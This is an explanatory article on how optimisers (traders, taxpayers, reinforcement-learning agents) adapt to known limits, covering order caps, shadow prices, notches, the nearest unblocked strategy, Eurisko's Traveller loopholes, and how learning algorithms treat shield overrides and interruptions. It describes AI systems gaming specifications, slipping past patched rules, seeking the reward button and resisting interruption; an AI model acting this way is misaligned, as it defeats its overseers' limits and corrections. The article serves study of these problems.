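# How Optimisers Adapt to Known Limits

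## What counts as adapting to a known limit

People, firms and computer programs often pursue a goal under a rule that limits how far they may go, and they often know what the limit is. A driver reads the speed limit off a sign. A stockbroker knows the largest order an exchange will accept. Software that learns by trial and error can find out which of its moves a safety mechanism cancels. Knowing the limit changes behaviour, though not always as the rule-maker hoped. Some stay well within it, some go right up to it, and some look for a way around it.

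An *optimiser* is any person, firm or program that picks actions to raise some measure, such as profit or a score, with limited information and computing power. A *limit* is a rule that forbids, blocks or penalises actions beyond a stated point. A limit is *binding* when it changes the best choice, because the optimiser would go further without it. Many limits are not binding. For example, a motorway speed limit has no effect on a tractor that is too slow to reach it. The same limit can bind one optimiser and not another.

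### A trader with 12,000 shares

Suppose a trader wants to sell 12,000 shares on an exchange that rejects any single order for more than 10,000. Real exchanges publish such caps. MIAX (2023), a US exchange operator, set the default maximum on its Pearl Equities exchange at 25,000 shares per order and let member firms choose their own maximum, from 1 to 1,000,000 shares. The 10,000-share cap is binding for the trader with 12,000 shares to sell, but it would not be for a trader with 8,000. The cap's shadow price is what raising it by one share would be worth to the trader with 12,000. That trader can respond to the cap in at least six ways.

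- Stop short with a margin. The trader sends one order for 9,000 and keeps the rest. This makes sense if the count might be off, or if a breach would cost far more than a few unsold shares.
- Sit at the limit. One order for exactly 10,000 goes in, and 2,000 shares stay unsold.
- Split. The trader sends two orders for 6,000 each. Both pass, and all 12,000 shares go.
- Hurry. If the cap takes effect at noon, the trader sells everything at five to twelve. Traders who expect an exchange to stop trading altogether have a similar motive, and economists call the rush that may follow the magnet effect.
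- Rely on the enforcer. The trader types in 12,000 without checking and leaves it to the exchange to catch the excess. A rejection costs a moment's delay. Some enforcers cut an oversized action down to size instead of refusing it, and then even the delay disappears.
- Switch to a permitted substitute. The trader sells futures whose value follows the share price, or finds a private buyer for the whole block, and the cap covers neither. Writers on AI safety have a name for the permitted action most like the forbidden one: the nearest unblocked strategy.

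Whether a limit binds depends on which quantity is considered. When a trader splits an order to stay under a cap on order size, the cap changes the size of each order, but it doesn't change the day's total if the trader can send as many orders as they like.

The trader could also ask the exchange to authorise an order above its cap, but that would be trying to move the limit rather than adapting to it. Draft rules in the *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, would require every exchange to have a procedure for authorising such orders. A member firm would have to request the authorisation, which would be temporary and for exceptional circumstances.

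### Compliance or gaming

A motorist who drives at exactly 50 in a 50 zone isn't cheating, because the rule exists to keep cars from going faster than 50. Staying close to a limit, or benefiting from doing so, is not a sign of bad faith.

An optimiser games a limit when it meets the limit's wording but defeats its purpose. This definition extends to rules an idea first applied to objectives. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without stacking anything. Another example is a student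 who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework and learns nothing.

Whether the two orders for 6,000 are gaming depends on what the cap is for, and caps on orders serve more than one purpose. In the United States, the market access rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to have controls that stop orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or look like mistakes. If the cap is meant to limit credit, and 10,000 shares is the most a broker can afford to stand behind for one client, two orders for 6,000 exceed that limit just as one order for 12,000 would, so splitting defeats the rule. If the cap is meant to catch mistakes, a trader who means to sell 12,000 and sends two orders for 6,000 has made none, so there was nothing to catch. And if the exchange is worried that one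 big order will knock the price down, two smaller sales some time apart may be what it wanted.

Automatic order slicing can defeat a cap on order size that is meant to catch mistakes. A trader who means to sell 1,200 shares may type 12,000, and the software will then split the order into two pieces that each fit under the cap. In a supervisory briefing of February 2026, available on the website of the Dutch markets authority, the AFM, ESMA wrote that firms should apply their size limits to the original "parent" order as well as to the "child" orders cut from it. Firms should also keep a running total of the child orders in case a faulty algorithm keeps sending them in a loop. With those checks in place, routine slicing doesn't undermine the cap's purpose. But ESMA also wrote that traders should not be able to get past a hard block, meaning a limit they have no power to override, by slicing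 an order that the block has already stopped. Routine slicing and slicing after a block can look identical in the exchange's records, but they differ in whether somebody had already had a chance to ask if the order was a mistake.

Relying on the enforcer is harder to classify. The oversized order never executes, so no single attempt does the damage the cap is meant to prevent. Yet the briefing says firms should run their own controls rather than rely solely on the exchange's, and it recommends that repeated warnings from a firm's internal checks alert monitoring staff. Regulators want two layers of checking, and a trader who relies only on the last layer has removed the other. Stopping short of a limit or sitting at it will rarely defeat the limit's purpose, while hurrying and substitution may or may not.

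Lawyers faced this problem before AI researchers did. In the European Court of Justice's *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000), a German company had sold starch products to two Swiss firms in 1987 and collected the refunds that the European Community then paid on farm exports. The Swiss firms had the same address in Lucerne and the same management. As soon as Swiss customs released the goods, the same transport took them, unaltered, back to Germany or on to Italy. The refunds were high and the import duties low, so the round trip was profitable. German customs demanded about 320,000 marks back.

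However, the paperwork was in order. The goods had left the Community, and Swiss customs had certified their entry. The European Commission accepted that the export regulation itself gave no ground for reclaiming the money. It argued instead from a general principle against abuse of rights, under which a trader abuses a rule by artificially creating the conditions for a benefit, essentially to gain an advantage contrary to the rule's purpose. The company answered that this principle was too general to be a clear legal basis for reclaiming the money, and that in any case its Swiss buyer, not the company, had sent the goods home. According to Bobic's thesis on the abuse of EU law, the Court introduced two criteria: conduct that goes against the purpose of the rules, and an intention to obtain an advantage from them.

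The company's complaint about clarity also has some force outside the courtroom. A trader can check 6,000 against 10,000 instantly, but checking a plan against a purpose is slower and less certain, especially if nobody has written the purpose down. Krakovna and colleagues conceded something similar for AI systems, writing that gaming and welcome ingenuity lie on one spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. Their example of welcome ingenuity is a pivotal move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that astonished human experts. The designers wanted a win, so nobody minded how it came about. Krakovna and colleagues' definition of gaming also has no counterpart to the Court's second criterion. The robot arm satisfied the wording of its goal without serving the purpose, whether or not its software can be said to have intentions. A test based only on purpose therefore works for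 both traders and programs.

### Three ways of knowing a limit

The rule-maker may publish the limit. Everyone can then read it and knows that others can too, which matters in a market where traders try to guess one another's next move. Publication can be partial. Under ESMA's draft, exchanges would publish the price boundaries within which they match orders and the minimum length of a trading halt, and would send the fuller technical parameters to the national regulator once a year. They would not have to publish the exact number of orders per second they accept from a member.

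Someone may also tell the optimiser the limit directly, before or as it chooses. For example, a compliance officer might phone a trader, or a user might write the limit into a language model's instructions. What the AFM briefing calls a soft block also works this way. It warns a trader whose order is nearing a limit and makes them re-enter something before the order can go through. A direct statement can include the reason for the limit as well as the number, and a trader who knows the reason can better judge whether splitting an order would go against it.

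The remaining way to learn of a limit is to run into it. If an exchange rejects an order for 12,000 shares and accepts one for 9,000, the cap lies between the two. A program that keeps sending orders and halves the gap each time needs only five more to place a fixed cap within 100 shares. A rejection shows roughly where the cap was at that moment, but not why it exists or that it may change. The optimiser must also register that it was blocked to learn anything from the rejection.

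A programmer usually reads the rulebook and writes the cap of 10,000 into a trading program's code, so the program keeps to the cap without having discovered it. In that case the firm has adapted to the limit, through the program.

### Circuit breakers, price limits, learning agents and shields

A *circuit breaker* is a mechanism that halts or constrains trading after a large price move. EU law requires exchanges to have one. The most common form is the trading halt, in which the exchange stops continuous trading in a security for some minutes or prolongs an auction whose price is too far from a reference. ESMA's draft would normally have exchanges measure the move against both a static reference, such as the previous day's closing price, which catches gradual moves over the day, and a dynamic reference, such as the average price over the last five minutes, which catches sudden ones.

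A *price limit*, also called a price band or price collar, is a type of circuit breaker that lets trading continue only within set bounds. With a reference price of 100 and a band of 10 per cent either way, trades can take place from 90 to 110. Buyers willing to pay 115 can queue at 110 and hope that somebody sells. The word "collar" can also mean a check that rejects individual orders at implausible prices. Like the size cap in the trader's example, that check is meant to screen out bad orders, whereas a circuit breaker is meant to calm the market as a whole.

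A *reinforcement-learning agent* is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step it receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action; the surroundings change, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the standard formula for what the agent tries to make large, the return:

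R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The formula represents the designer's purpose only to the extent that the rewards capture it.

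A *safety shield* is a component outside the learning agent that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. Control engineers call it a safety filter. Alshiekh and colleagues build theirs before training starts, from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. The statement can be as simple as "the water in the tank never falls below one litre". To keep a car from going over a cliff, the shield must slow it long before the edge, because past a certain point braking won't help. The limit the agent meets is therefore some way back from the danger.

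Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent, and the position determines how the agent learns of the limit. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions at every step, which amounts to stating the limit. A shield placed after the agent replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one. An *override* is any case in which the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose, and an agent with the shield after it can learn of the limit only through overrides and their consequences. In both positions the shield interferes as little as possible, so the agent can operate right at the limit. With the shield after it, an agent that never learns to avoid unsafe choices can keep relying on the correction.

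### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use theory to work out what an optimiser with a given goal and knowledge would do. The conclusions hold wherever the assumptions do, so theory can help identify which conditions matter, but it can't show how often real traders or programs meet them.

In a simulation, researchers can train the same agent many times, with and without the limit, and change one feature at a time, but the results describe only that algorithm in that artificial setting. Laboratory markets allow similar control with human traders. Experimenters randomly assign groups to trade with or without a halt, pay them according to their profits, and can attribute a difference between the groups to the halt. However, the stakes are small and the sessions are short.

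Field records, such as an exchange's log of orders and trades, come from people and firms with real money at risk. But prices approach a price limit on days when something has already happened, so a burst of selling just above the lower bound may be a response to the bound or to bad news. Researchers have to estimate what trading would have looked like without the bound, and their conclusions can be no more reliable than that estimate. Incident reports, in which a regulator or a company describes a particular case, show that a behaviour can occur outside the laboratory. Researchers cannot use them to estimate how often it occurs, because hardly anyone files a report when a trader or a program stops at the limit without incident.

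Evidence about one sort of optimiser does not necessarily apply to another. A human trader can read a rule, guess the reason for it and worry about a fine. A conventional trading algorithm follows the instructions its programmers wrote, and a reinforcement-learning agent learns only from its observations and rewards. If students in a laboratory market hurry to sell before a trading halt, that is a reason to test whether a learning agent does the same, but not evidence that it will.

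## Why optimisation pushes towards a limit

An optimiser moves towards a known limit whenever more of the restricted activity would still raise the measure it pursues. The mathematics of constrained optimisation makes this condition exact and quantifies the incentive to get past the limit.

### The best choice under a cap

Take again the trader with 12,000 shares to sell, and let q be the number sold, in thousands. Selling the first share gains the trader $12 compared with keeping it. Sales push the price down, so the gain on each further share shrinks, by $1 for every thousand sold. In thousands of dollars, the trader's profit is

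profit = 12q − q²/2

One more share adds 12 − q dollars to profit, which is positive until q reaches 12 and negative afterwards. Without a cap, the trader therefore sells 12,000 shares and makes $72,000. If the exchange caps each order at 10,000 shares and the trader may send only one order, the best choice is 10,000, for a profit of $70,000. At 9,000 shares the next one would still add $3, and at 9,900 it would add $2.10, so stopping anywhere short of the cap is less profitable than stopping at it. A trader with no interest in the cap will still reach it by adding shares as long as each one increases profit.

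The general method for such problems folds the limit into the objective. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, considers the problem of choosing x to make f(x) as large as possible while g(x) stays at or below c, and defines the Lagrangian

L(x) = f(x) − λ(g(x) − c)

The multiplier λ works like a charge on each unit of whatever the limit restricts. For the trader, L = 12q − q²/2 − λ(q − 10), and four conditions hold at the best choice:

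- 12 − q − λ = 0. The gain from one more unit equals the charge.
- q ≤ 10. The choice obeys the cap.
- λ ≥ 0. The charge is never a subsidy.
- λ(q − 10) = 0. Either the charge is zero or the trader is exactly at the cap. This is complementary slackness.

If λ = 0, then q = 12, which exceeds the cap. So q must be 10, and the first condition then gives λ = 2.

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. The mathematicians Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker presented them in 1950, but William Karush had already derived them in a 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago. According to Cottle (2012), Karush's name was added only in about the 1970s. The conditions don't always identify the best choice. Kuhn and Tucker's *Nonlinear Programming* gives an example in which the permitted region narrows to a sharp outward point. The best choice is at that point, but no multiplier satisfies the conditions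 there. If the objective has several peaks, the conditions can also hold at a choice that isn't the best one. Neither problem arises for the trader, whose profit has a single peak.

The multiplier is the limit's shadow price. With λ = 2, raising the cap by one share is worth about $2 to the trader. Raising it by a thousand shares is worth $1,500, not $2,000, because each further share brings in less. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that, in problems of this kind, the shadow price can overstate the benefit of loosening a limit and understate the harm of tightening it. Cutting the trader's cap from 10,000 to 8,000 shares costs $6,000, not the $4,000 calculated at $2 a share.

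| Cap (thousands) | Best quantity | Profit ($ thousands) | Shadow price ($ per share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 72 | 0 |
| 15 | 12 | 72 | 0 |

Kuhn and Tucker interpreted the multipliers as prices for scarce resources, with a price of zero for any resource that is left over. Under a cap of 15,000, the trader may sell 3,000 more shares than they want to, so they would pay nothing for permission to sell more. Under a cap of 12,000, the trader is exactly at the cap but would not sell more without it, and Osborne notes that the conditions allow this. An observer who sees someone at a limit therefore can't be sure that they would go further without it.

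### Margins

So far the trader has controlled q exactly. Suppose instead that the cap applies to the day's total and that several brokers do the selling. Together they may sell up to 1,000 shares more or fewer than planned, with every amount equally likely, and a total above 10,000 brings a fine of $20,000. A plan to sell 10,000 would exceed the cap half the time. Each thousand shares added to the plan beyond 9,000 raises the expected fine by $10,000 but profit before fines by less than $3,000. The best plan is therefore to sell 9,000, the largest amount that carries no risk of a fine, for an expected profit of about $67,300.

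If the brokers could be off by 2,000 either way, the best plan would be 8,000. With the original 1,000 and a fine of only $5,000, it would be 9,500, and the trader would accept a one in four chance of paying. So the margin depends on both the size of the fine and how well the optimiser can predict its own output. (Uncertainty about where the limit lies can also produce a margin, but an optimiser can often reduce that by testing.)

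Polluting firms show the predicted pattern. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006) used monthly records of individual plants' discharges into water from 1991 to 1999 to investigate why so many plants seemed to pollute less than the rules allowed. Plants whose discharges varied more from month to month had lower median discharges, which Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz took as strong evidence of a safety margin. These plants faced legal consequences for exceeding their limits. An optimiser has no such reason to leave a margin if an enforcer merely trims any excess back to the limit, without penalty.

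### Sudden and gradual penalties

Some rules let people exceed a threshold for a charge. Suppose the exchange charges $1 for every share above 10,000, and the trader again controls the total exactly. The trader then stops at 11,000 shares, because the gain on the next share has fallen to $1, and keeps $70,500 after paying $1,000. If the charge is $2 a share or more, the trader stops at 10,000. The shadow price is therefore also the smallest charge per share that would keep the trader at 10,000 without a cap.

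Now suppose the exchange charges a flat $1,000 fee for exceeding 10,000 shares. Because the fee doesn't grow with the excess, a trader who pays it has no reason to stop short of 12,000 shares, and makes $71,000 after the fee. If the fee were above $2,000, the trader would stop at 10,000.

Economists call a threshold where the rate changes a *kink*, and one where the total bill jumps a *notch*. The two have different effects on a group of traders who are like this one except in how much they want to sell. With the gradual charge (a kink), traders who would otherwise sell between 10,000 and 11,000 all stop at 10,000, and those who want to sell more sell 1,000 fewer than they would like. With the flat fee (a notch), traders who would otherwise sell between 10,000 and about 11,400 all stop at 10,000. Those who want to sell more than that pay the fee and sell as many as they want, so nobody ends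 up between 10,000 and about 11,400.

Real notches can be large. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a review of such thresholds in tax systems, describes an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim half of up to $2,000 in deposits, but only a fifth at $30,001, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

Few people can set their income exactly. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models taxpayers who must choose from a scattered set of possible incomes near the one they want. In the model, a kink produces a symmetrical heap of people around the threshold, while a notch produces a lopsided one, with an excess just below the threshold and a shortage, though not a complete gap, just above. The shape can also show what people believe about a rule. The bottom threshold of South Africa's income tax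 is legally a kink, but the heap there was lopsided, as if taxpayers expected a notch.

Sudden thresholds can still have advantages despite these distortions. Slemrod finds gradual schedules better for welfare unless sudden ones are cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice. Blinder and Rosen, in *Notches*, concede that abrupt thresholds in welfare programmes, such as the loss of public housing at a certain income, deserve their bad reputation, but argue that thresholds are worth serious consideration when a government wants to encourage or discourage a particular activity.

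### Splitting a total into parts

The one-order restriction was artificial. Two orders of 6,000 bring the profit back to the full $72,000, so splitting pays whenever the second order costs less than $2,000 to send. The shadow price is $2 a share, but the matching digit is a coincidence. With a cap of 8,000, the shadow price is $4 a share and a second order is worth $8,000. A tighter cap can make several orders worthwhile. Under a cap of 5,000, one order earns $47,500, two earn $70,000 and three earn $72,000. If each extra order cost $3,000, the trader would send a second but not a third.

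Getting round one limit can also cause another to bind. Suppose the trader's broker won't provide credit for more than 11,000 shares in a day. While the exchange's cap holds the trader to 10,000, the credit limit has a shadow price of zero. Once the trader splits the order to get round the cap, the credit limit binds, with a shadow price of $1 a share. A rule-maker who looks only at which limits bind today may conclude that the others are unnecessary.

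The same incentive arises wherever a rule treats a total differently from the sum of its parts. Let C(x) be the charge for a single item of size x. Splitting an item lowers the total charge if C(a) + C(b) is less than C(a + b), and merging items lowers it if C(a) + C(b) is more. For example, neighbours may order together to get a shop's discount on large purchases. Rearrangement gains nothing only if the two are equal for every a and b, which in practice means that the charge is strictly proportional to size.

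Jerusalem's municipal property tax is a clear example. Slemrod reports that in one zone in 2010, the annual rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, with the higher rate applied to the whole floor area. The tax was therefore 8,136 shekels in total for two flats of 100 square metres and 10,940 for one flat of 200. Slemrod mentions, as an anecdote, that some people buy two adjacent flats under the threshold and knock down the wall between them, so they have a single home taxed at the lower rate.

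Limits on financial risk can have the same flaw. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that any sound measure of risk should have. One is *subadditivity*, which means that the measured risk of two positions held together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Some widely used measures lack this property. One such measure reports the smallest loss L such that the chance of losing more than L is at most 5 per cent. Suppose two unrelated loans each have a 4 per cent chance of losing $100. The measured risk of each loan alone is zero, but together they have a 7.84 per cent chance of at least one default, so their combined measured risk is $100. If a bank uses this measure to apply its risk limit to each desk separately, each desk has a reason to hold one loan, although this makes the bank as a whole no safer.

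A rule-maker can remove the reward for splitting by applying the rule to the total, as ESMA advised firms to do with parent orders. But then someone has to decide which orders, desks or flats belong to the same total. For example, two accounts in the names of two relatives may or may not count together. The trader in the example varied only one number, but most optimisers can also change what kind of action they take, and a limit on one kind does not restrict the others.

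### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, built a general argument on this in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. He worries about programmers who try to correct an AI system's bad behaviour by adding a penalty for each instance they notice.

Yudkowsky imagines a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As its abilities grow, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers see the plan and subtract 100 points for administering heroin, so the system plans to use cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it looks into inventing a new one. As the penalties broaden, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign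 for voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty, the system goes back to helping with the rubbish, and everything seems well. By the time it thinks of altering human brains to produce their own opiates, it has become too capable for the programmers to edit.

Three premises support the argument.

1. The system selects actions by their results, or by some other search in which whatever made the forbidden action attractive can also make a similar action attractive. If heroin scores highly because it produces intense pleasure, cocaine will score highly too.
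2. The space of possible actions is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden one. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves almost the same purpose. Nobody can check every chemical, let alone every plan.
3. The programmers can't state exactly what they value. Chess is also too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a program can recognise a win with certainty, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to define good play.

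If all three hold, each penalty removes one bad option and leaves similar ones available. The patched system may behave well for a while because it can't yet find the next one. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch covers enough.

The shadow price helps explain why a patch can achieve so little. Suppose heroin scores 100 on the system's measure, cocaine 99 and telling jokes 20. Forbidding heroin lowers the system's best available score by only one point. To make jokes the best option, the programmers would have to find and forbid everything that scores above 20.

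However, the premises imply only that the system will move to the best option still available, which may not be the one nearest to the forbidden option. The two will be similar only if similar actions have similar scores. If the best remaining plan is quite different, watching for plans similar to the forbidden one won't help. The article says only that the next-best option "may be" very similar.

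Yudkowsky also appeals to human behaviour. People who expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of a law often respond to a ban with something that barely escapes its wording. Slemrod's review gives two examples. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers responded with a three-wheeled "motorcycle" whose long benches seated up to eight passengers. After Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon appeared. Both products closely resembled cars because customers still wanted cars.

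The remedy in the Arbital article is to replace the list of forbidden actions with a list of permitted ones. An AI system would then work within categories that people have approved, and it couldn't take new options until somebody had considered them. The drawback is that this also rules out good ideas that nobody has approved yet.

In comments on the article, Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of the reasoning but thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus some improvised penalties, because such a design looks doomed. He argued that someone who wants a result they can't define explicitly should build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. Yudkowsky expected advanced systems to end up maximising something over a rich space of options whatever their designers intended. The two therefore disagreed about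 which systems would satisfy the first premise, but not about what happens to a system that satisfies all three.

Stuart Armstrong, also an AI safety researcher, looked for a way to keep the patches but change how the system uses them. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one. The owner then adds rules about blue, red and black vases. Armstrong suggested that the robot should treat the growing list as evidence and ask what general behaviour the patches are meant to prevent. It might conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. The robot has to generalise even to follow the rule about white vases, since that rule applies in every room and every kind of light. Armstrong also hoped that enough varied patches would let a system infer restrictions that nobody had listed, such as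 not imprisoning small children.

This is an objection to the second premise, because the programmers don't have to list the neighbours if the system works out the boundary for itself. The system should do this most easily when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole, as "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white, blue, red or black vases". But sometimes the loophole is simpler. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for good work, "get the button pressed" fits the robot's experience at least as well as "do good work", and it is easier to learn. Armstrong raised a similar danger, that a system might learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches.

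Yudkowsky doubted that labelled examples would be enough to teach a system a concept such as "poisonous". The set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, and a list of examples is unlikely to capture all of it. A system that already has a good concept of poison may need only a few examples to see that poison is what they have in common. But understanding the rule does not ensure that the system will apply it when a loophole would score higher.

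### Eurisko's fuel tenders

An AI program ran into this kind of patching in 1981. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written Eurisko, which made discoveries by applying rules of thumb to concepts and revising both based on the results. Lenat entered it in a national tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of up to 100 ships with an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of published rules. Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program simulated some 10,000 battles before the tournament and that its fleet won easily.

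One rule required every fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of the battle, in ships serving as fuel tenders. The designers evidently expected players to build supply ships for this. One of Eurisko's rules of thumb suggested letting two roles coincide, and Lenat wrote in *Nature of Heuristics II* that it led to warships that also counted as tenders. These tenders could serve as reserves. When ships in the front line suffered moderate damage, they changed places with the fresh warships in the rear. The rules explicitly allowed such exchanges, but players had used them only in desperation, since they usually had little but supply ships left to send forward.

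The program also exploited thresholds. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Lenat reported that Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, and the ship fought on as before.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to stop ships from swapping places so quickly. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of them, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. Eurisko won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if the program entered and won in 1983, and Lenat withdrew it.

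The game's rules were rich enough to satisfy Yudkowsky's second premise, and the program's search satisfied the first. The goal of winning was exact, but it did not include the organisers' wish for plausible fleets. Most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour, so the new fleet was not especially close to the old one. The tournament is therefore better evidence that patches leave other openings than that the next opening will be nearby. The results also came from Lenat and Eurisko working together. Lenat reviewed the results each morning, discarded poor ideas and rewarded good ones, and he credited the 1981 win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

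### When the pressure is weak or absent

An optimiser has no reason to approach a limit that isn't binding, like the trader's cap of 15,000. Even a powerful search will stop short of a limit if moving closer makes the result worse. Eurisko's first fleet had 96 ships, although the rules allowed 100, and the program derived from its simulations the general rule that the best designs were nearly, but not quite, extreme.

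The pressure is also weak when the objective is nearly flat. Under the cap of 10,000 the trader already makes 97 per cent of the greatest possible profit, and with a cap of 11,000 it would make more than 99 per cent. Close to the peak, the loss from a cap shrinks with the square of the gap between the cap and the free optimum, so halving the gap cuts the loss to a quarter. A small fee or a little extra effort is then enough to make evasion unprofitable. A program that learns from noisy rewards may not detect the difference.

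A *satisficer* looks for a result that is good enough and then stops. If the trader wanted only $60,000, selling about 7,100 shares would be enough, and the cap wouldn't matter. A trader who wanted $71,000 would need to sell about 10,600 shares, more than a single order allows, and so would have as much reason as any maximiser to look for a way around the cap. A modest target therefore removes the pressure only if the optimiser can reach it within the rules. A satisficer may still take harmful actions, since a forbidden action, or one close to it, may also be good enough.

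An objective that already contains the rule's purpose removes the pressure towards the limit most completely. Suppose the exchange set its cap because every share sold imposes a cost of $2 on other people, and the trader cares about that cost as much as about profit. The trader's objective becomes 10q − q²/2, which peaks at exactly 10. The cap's shadow price falls to zero, and two orders of 6,000 would leave the trader worse off than one of 10,000. If the trader counted only half the cost, the pressure would be reduced but not removed, because the peak would be at 11 and the cap would bind again with a shadow price of $1. Yudkowsky's third premise is that nobody knows how to write down the full cost for human values in general.

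## Which learning algorithms take an override into account

The trader knew the cap and could calculate the best response to it, but a reinforcement-learning agent behind a safety shield may learn about the shield only from being overridden. Whether the agent learns the best behaviour under the shield depends on its learning algorithm. Some widely used algorithms instead learn the behaviour that would be best if the shield never overrode the agent.

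### A robot that people interrupt

It can be good for an agent to ignore overrides when learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The owner still wants the robot to go out, but a robot that counts the interruptions as part of the job has a reason to stay inside.

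Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, a property they called safe interruptibility. They modelled an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, not as an event in its surroundings. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, is not, but a small change to its update rule makes it so.

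### Adding overrides to the standard model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work to a much broader class of overrides. They started from the usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states, S
- a set of actions, A
- the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
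- the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- the discount factor γ, as in the formula for the return

The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. In the usual model, the agent always carries out the action it chooses. Langlois and Everitt added a sixth part to the model, a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that a is the action carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. They called the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. If P_A(a | π, s) always equals π(a | s), there are no overrides and the model reduces to the usual one. A shield that forbids certain actions can set their probabilities to zero and scale up the probabilities of the others.

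The function depends on the whole policy, not just on the choice in the current state, so the model covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed. It also covers unintended limits, such as a damaged motor in a robot.

### What the four algorithms learn

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa keep a table of action values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then carrying on. Suppose action a takes effect in state s, brings reward r and leads to state s′. The algorithm then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

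target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

The algorithms differ in which next action a′ they put into this formula.

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in s′.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not it would take effect.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really takes effect in s′.

Without overrides, the two versions of Sarsa are the same algorithm, and under standard conditions all three methods find the best policy. Overrides can cause the methods to learn different policies. Q-learning's target does not depend on P_A, so its solution is the best policy for a world without overrides, as Langlois and Everitt showed. The same is true of virtual Sarsa, which is essentially Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa.

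Empirical Sarsa values the next state by what will actually happen there, including any override. But it chooses the current action with the highest value as if that action were certain to go through, so it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action. Sometimes there is no stable policy for it to converge to. Langlois and Everitt constructed a case in which the override occurs only if the policy picks a particular action with certainty. That action has the highest value until the agent is certain to pick it, and then it no longer does.

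The fourth case is direct reward maximisation. An evolution strategy, for example, tries whole policies, compares their total rewards and generates new variants of the better ones. It doesn't require information about why a policy scored badly. If it finds the best policy, that policy is the best one with the overrides in place.

| Algorithm | Override of the present action | Later overrides |
|---|---|---|
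| Q-learning | Ignores | Ignores |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores | Ignores |
| Empirical Sarsa | Ignores | Accounts for |
| Reward maximisation | Accounts for | Accounts for |

### A car with a governor

Suppose an agent drives a car and earns a reward of 3 for each step at high speed, 2 at medium speed and 0 at a standstill. When the agent chooses high speed, a governor stops the car nine times in ten. The governor never interferes with a choice of medium speed. Choosing high speed therefore earns 0.3 per step on average, and choosing medium speed earns 2.

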